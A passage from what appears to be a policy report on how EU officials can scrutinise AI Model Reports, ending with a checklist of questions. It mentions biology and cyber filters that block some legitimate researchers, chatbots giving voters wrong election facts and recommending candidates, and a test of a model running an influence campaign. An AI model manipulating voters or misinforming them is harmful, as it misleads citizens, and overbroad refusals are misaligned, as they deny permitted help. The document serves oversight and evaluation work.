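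A model can also refuse a whole category of requests when it cannot distinguish good uses from bad ones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for sexual images. A model cannot verify that the person shown has consented, so many developers reasonably refuse all nudity, which does little harm to other users. The biology and cyber filters on Claude Fable make a similar tradeoff but do more harm, since they also block some legitimate researchers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how easily people can get the same help elsewhere. Help with ordinary emails is so easy to find that blocking it achieves almost nothing, but blocking the discovery of unknown flaws may stop an attacker who has no other way to find them.

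Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also accept that some outputs, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

### Whether the effects on society are small

Claims about small effects are the hardest to support with tests of a model. Supporting one requires knowing how many people or organisations are exposed, what effect each exposure has, what would have happened without the product, and how people respond. Tests can help with the effect of each exposure, but the other information comes from outside the model.

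In Brenholt's election scenario, 400,000 people receive political messages from a companion app. Suppose 0.5% of them, or 2,000 people, vote differently than they would have after ordinary campaigning. If the app grows to 4 million users, the same percentage is 20,000 votes, enough to decide many close elections. Tests of the model would give the same results in both cases.

The 0.5% is also hard to measure. Anthropic tested whether the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign by itself. The score was in the range Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. But Anthropic reasonably called the result inconclusive, because the model had apparently reached the top of what the test can measure and the targets were simulated people. For the same reasons, the test cannot support a claim that the effects would be small.

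AI models can cause harm at scale without an attacker. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information, and chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates, as McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. A test can count a chatbot's wrong answers but cannot show how many people stayed at home or went to the wrong place to vote because of them.

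Some effects come from many products together. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that because any realistic image could now be AI-generated, everyone has to find new ways to judge what is authentic. Each provider could plausibly report that its contribution to this was small.

A Model Report can at best make the claim checkable by giving the estimate, the assumed numbers of users and attackers, and the basis for each. The official can then compare these numbers with what happens after release, which isn't possible if the report only calls the effects "limited".

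### Why the law assesses models anyway

Although three of the four claims depend heavily on the product, the strongest reason for the EU to regulate models as well is that many products share the same cause of failure. If 2,000 companies build on Brenholt's model, a dangerous tendency in its weights reaches all of them, and Brenholt can correct it once in training. Otherwise, each company would have to find the problem and build its own safeguard, and some would do neither. Gardhouse and colleagues, who are critical of the Act, agree that some risks are best handled at the model level, such as a model reproducing sensitive training data or generating prohibited content.

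Unlike its customers, including the IT company, the developer can also test the helpful-only version, inspect the model's internal activity and change its training. Without tests by the developer or by evaluators to whom it gives access, nobody could properly support even the claim about what the product cannot do.

Finally, some decisions come before any product exists. Brenholt cannot recall the weights once it has published them or a thief has copied them, so it would be too late to decide after seeing which products people build.

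*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor say that testing and aligning models is useful but too narrow. For the Code, the practical question is whether the people who assess the model learn enough about the products that use it.

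### The critique in *Regulating AI Agents*

Gardhouse and colleagues' broadest objection is that the EU AI Act regulates "artifacts", or separate models and systems, on the assumption that their risks can be identified in advance. An agent's risks depend on its tools, permissions and surroundings. When these change, the risk can rise without triggering stricter duties.

The Code addresses part of this problem. As the article acknowledges, Signatories must test the model with the tools and scaffolding they expect people to use. A material change in the model's tools or integrations is also a reason to update the Model Report, but Brenholt can act on a change only if it finds out about it.

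The second objection is that too many parties share responsibility. The maintenance agent might use remote-access software from another company that is neither a model provider nor a system provider under the Act. An update to that software could let the agent reach machines it couldn't reach before. The Act relies mainly on contracts for such cases, and the Code cannot bind a toolmaker that never signed it. The critics are right about this, and a better Model Report would not solve the problem.

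The article also objects that regulators learn most of what they know before release, through reports that quickly go out of date. This is somewhat unfair to the Code, which requires continuous monitoring, reports on serious incidents and, for the most capable models, regular updates. Still, the AI Office receives documents about the agent and does not continuously observe what it does. The workshop on embedded evaluations suggests that the AI Office is also aware of this gap.

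Gardhouse and colleagues analyse agents that use a model with systemic risk and also count as high-risk systems, so both sets of duties apply. Fewer duties apply to an agent outside the high-risk categories, and the gaps they describe may be wider for such an agent.

They consider applying the strictest duties according to the developer's size instead, as recent laws in California and New York do. This avoids having to classify each model or system, but a small company can also build a dangerous agent. Their more practical suggestion is to pool the information that authorities already collect under the Act, for instance in the AI Office. The official could then compare Brenholt's assumptions about the maintenance agent with what a national authority has learned from the IT company. This would require no new tests, but someone would have to set up the exchange, since Article 75 does not make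 it routine.

### Questions to put to a Model Report

The references are to the Measures that require the relevant information. If the Model Report doesn't contain an answer, the official can ask Brenholt or the company that built the product.

1. Which version of the model did the testers use, and how does the product's version differ? (7.1(3))
2. Does the product have any tool, permission, data source, fine-tuning or second model that the tests lacked? (7.3(1)(b) and (e))
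3. If the claim is that the product cannot do something, how hard did the testers try, and were the scores still rising when they stopped? (7.3(1)(e))
4. If the claim is that it rarely does something, are there separate failure rates for chats and agent tasks, and what is the product's own mix? (7.1(2) and 7.3(1)(e))
5. Did the graders check what the model did with its tools, as well as what it wrote? (7.3(1)(e) and (f))
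6. How much higher would the risk be without safeguards, and does this product have the ones that make the difference? (7.3(1)(d) and 7.3(2))
7. Does the product use a system prompt that Brenholt tested, or one that Brenholt has never seen? (7.1(4)(d))
8. How many users, attackers and affected people does the risk estimate assume, and what is the evidence for each number? (7.3(1)(b) and (d))
9. Which changes to the product would invalidate the reasons for accepting the risk, and who would notice them? (7.2(2))
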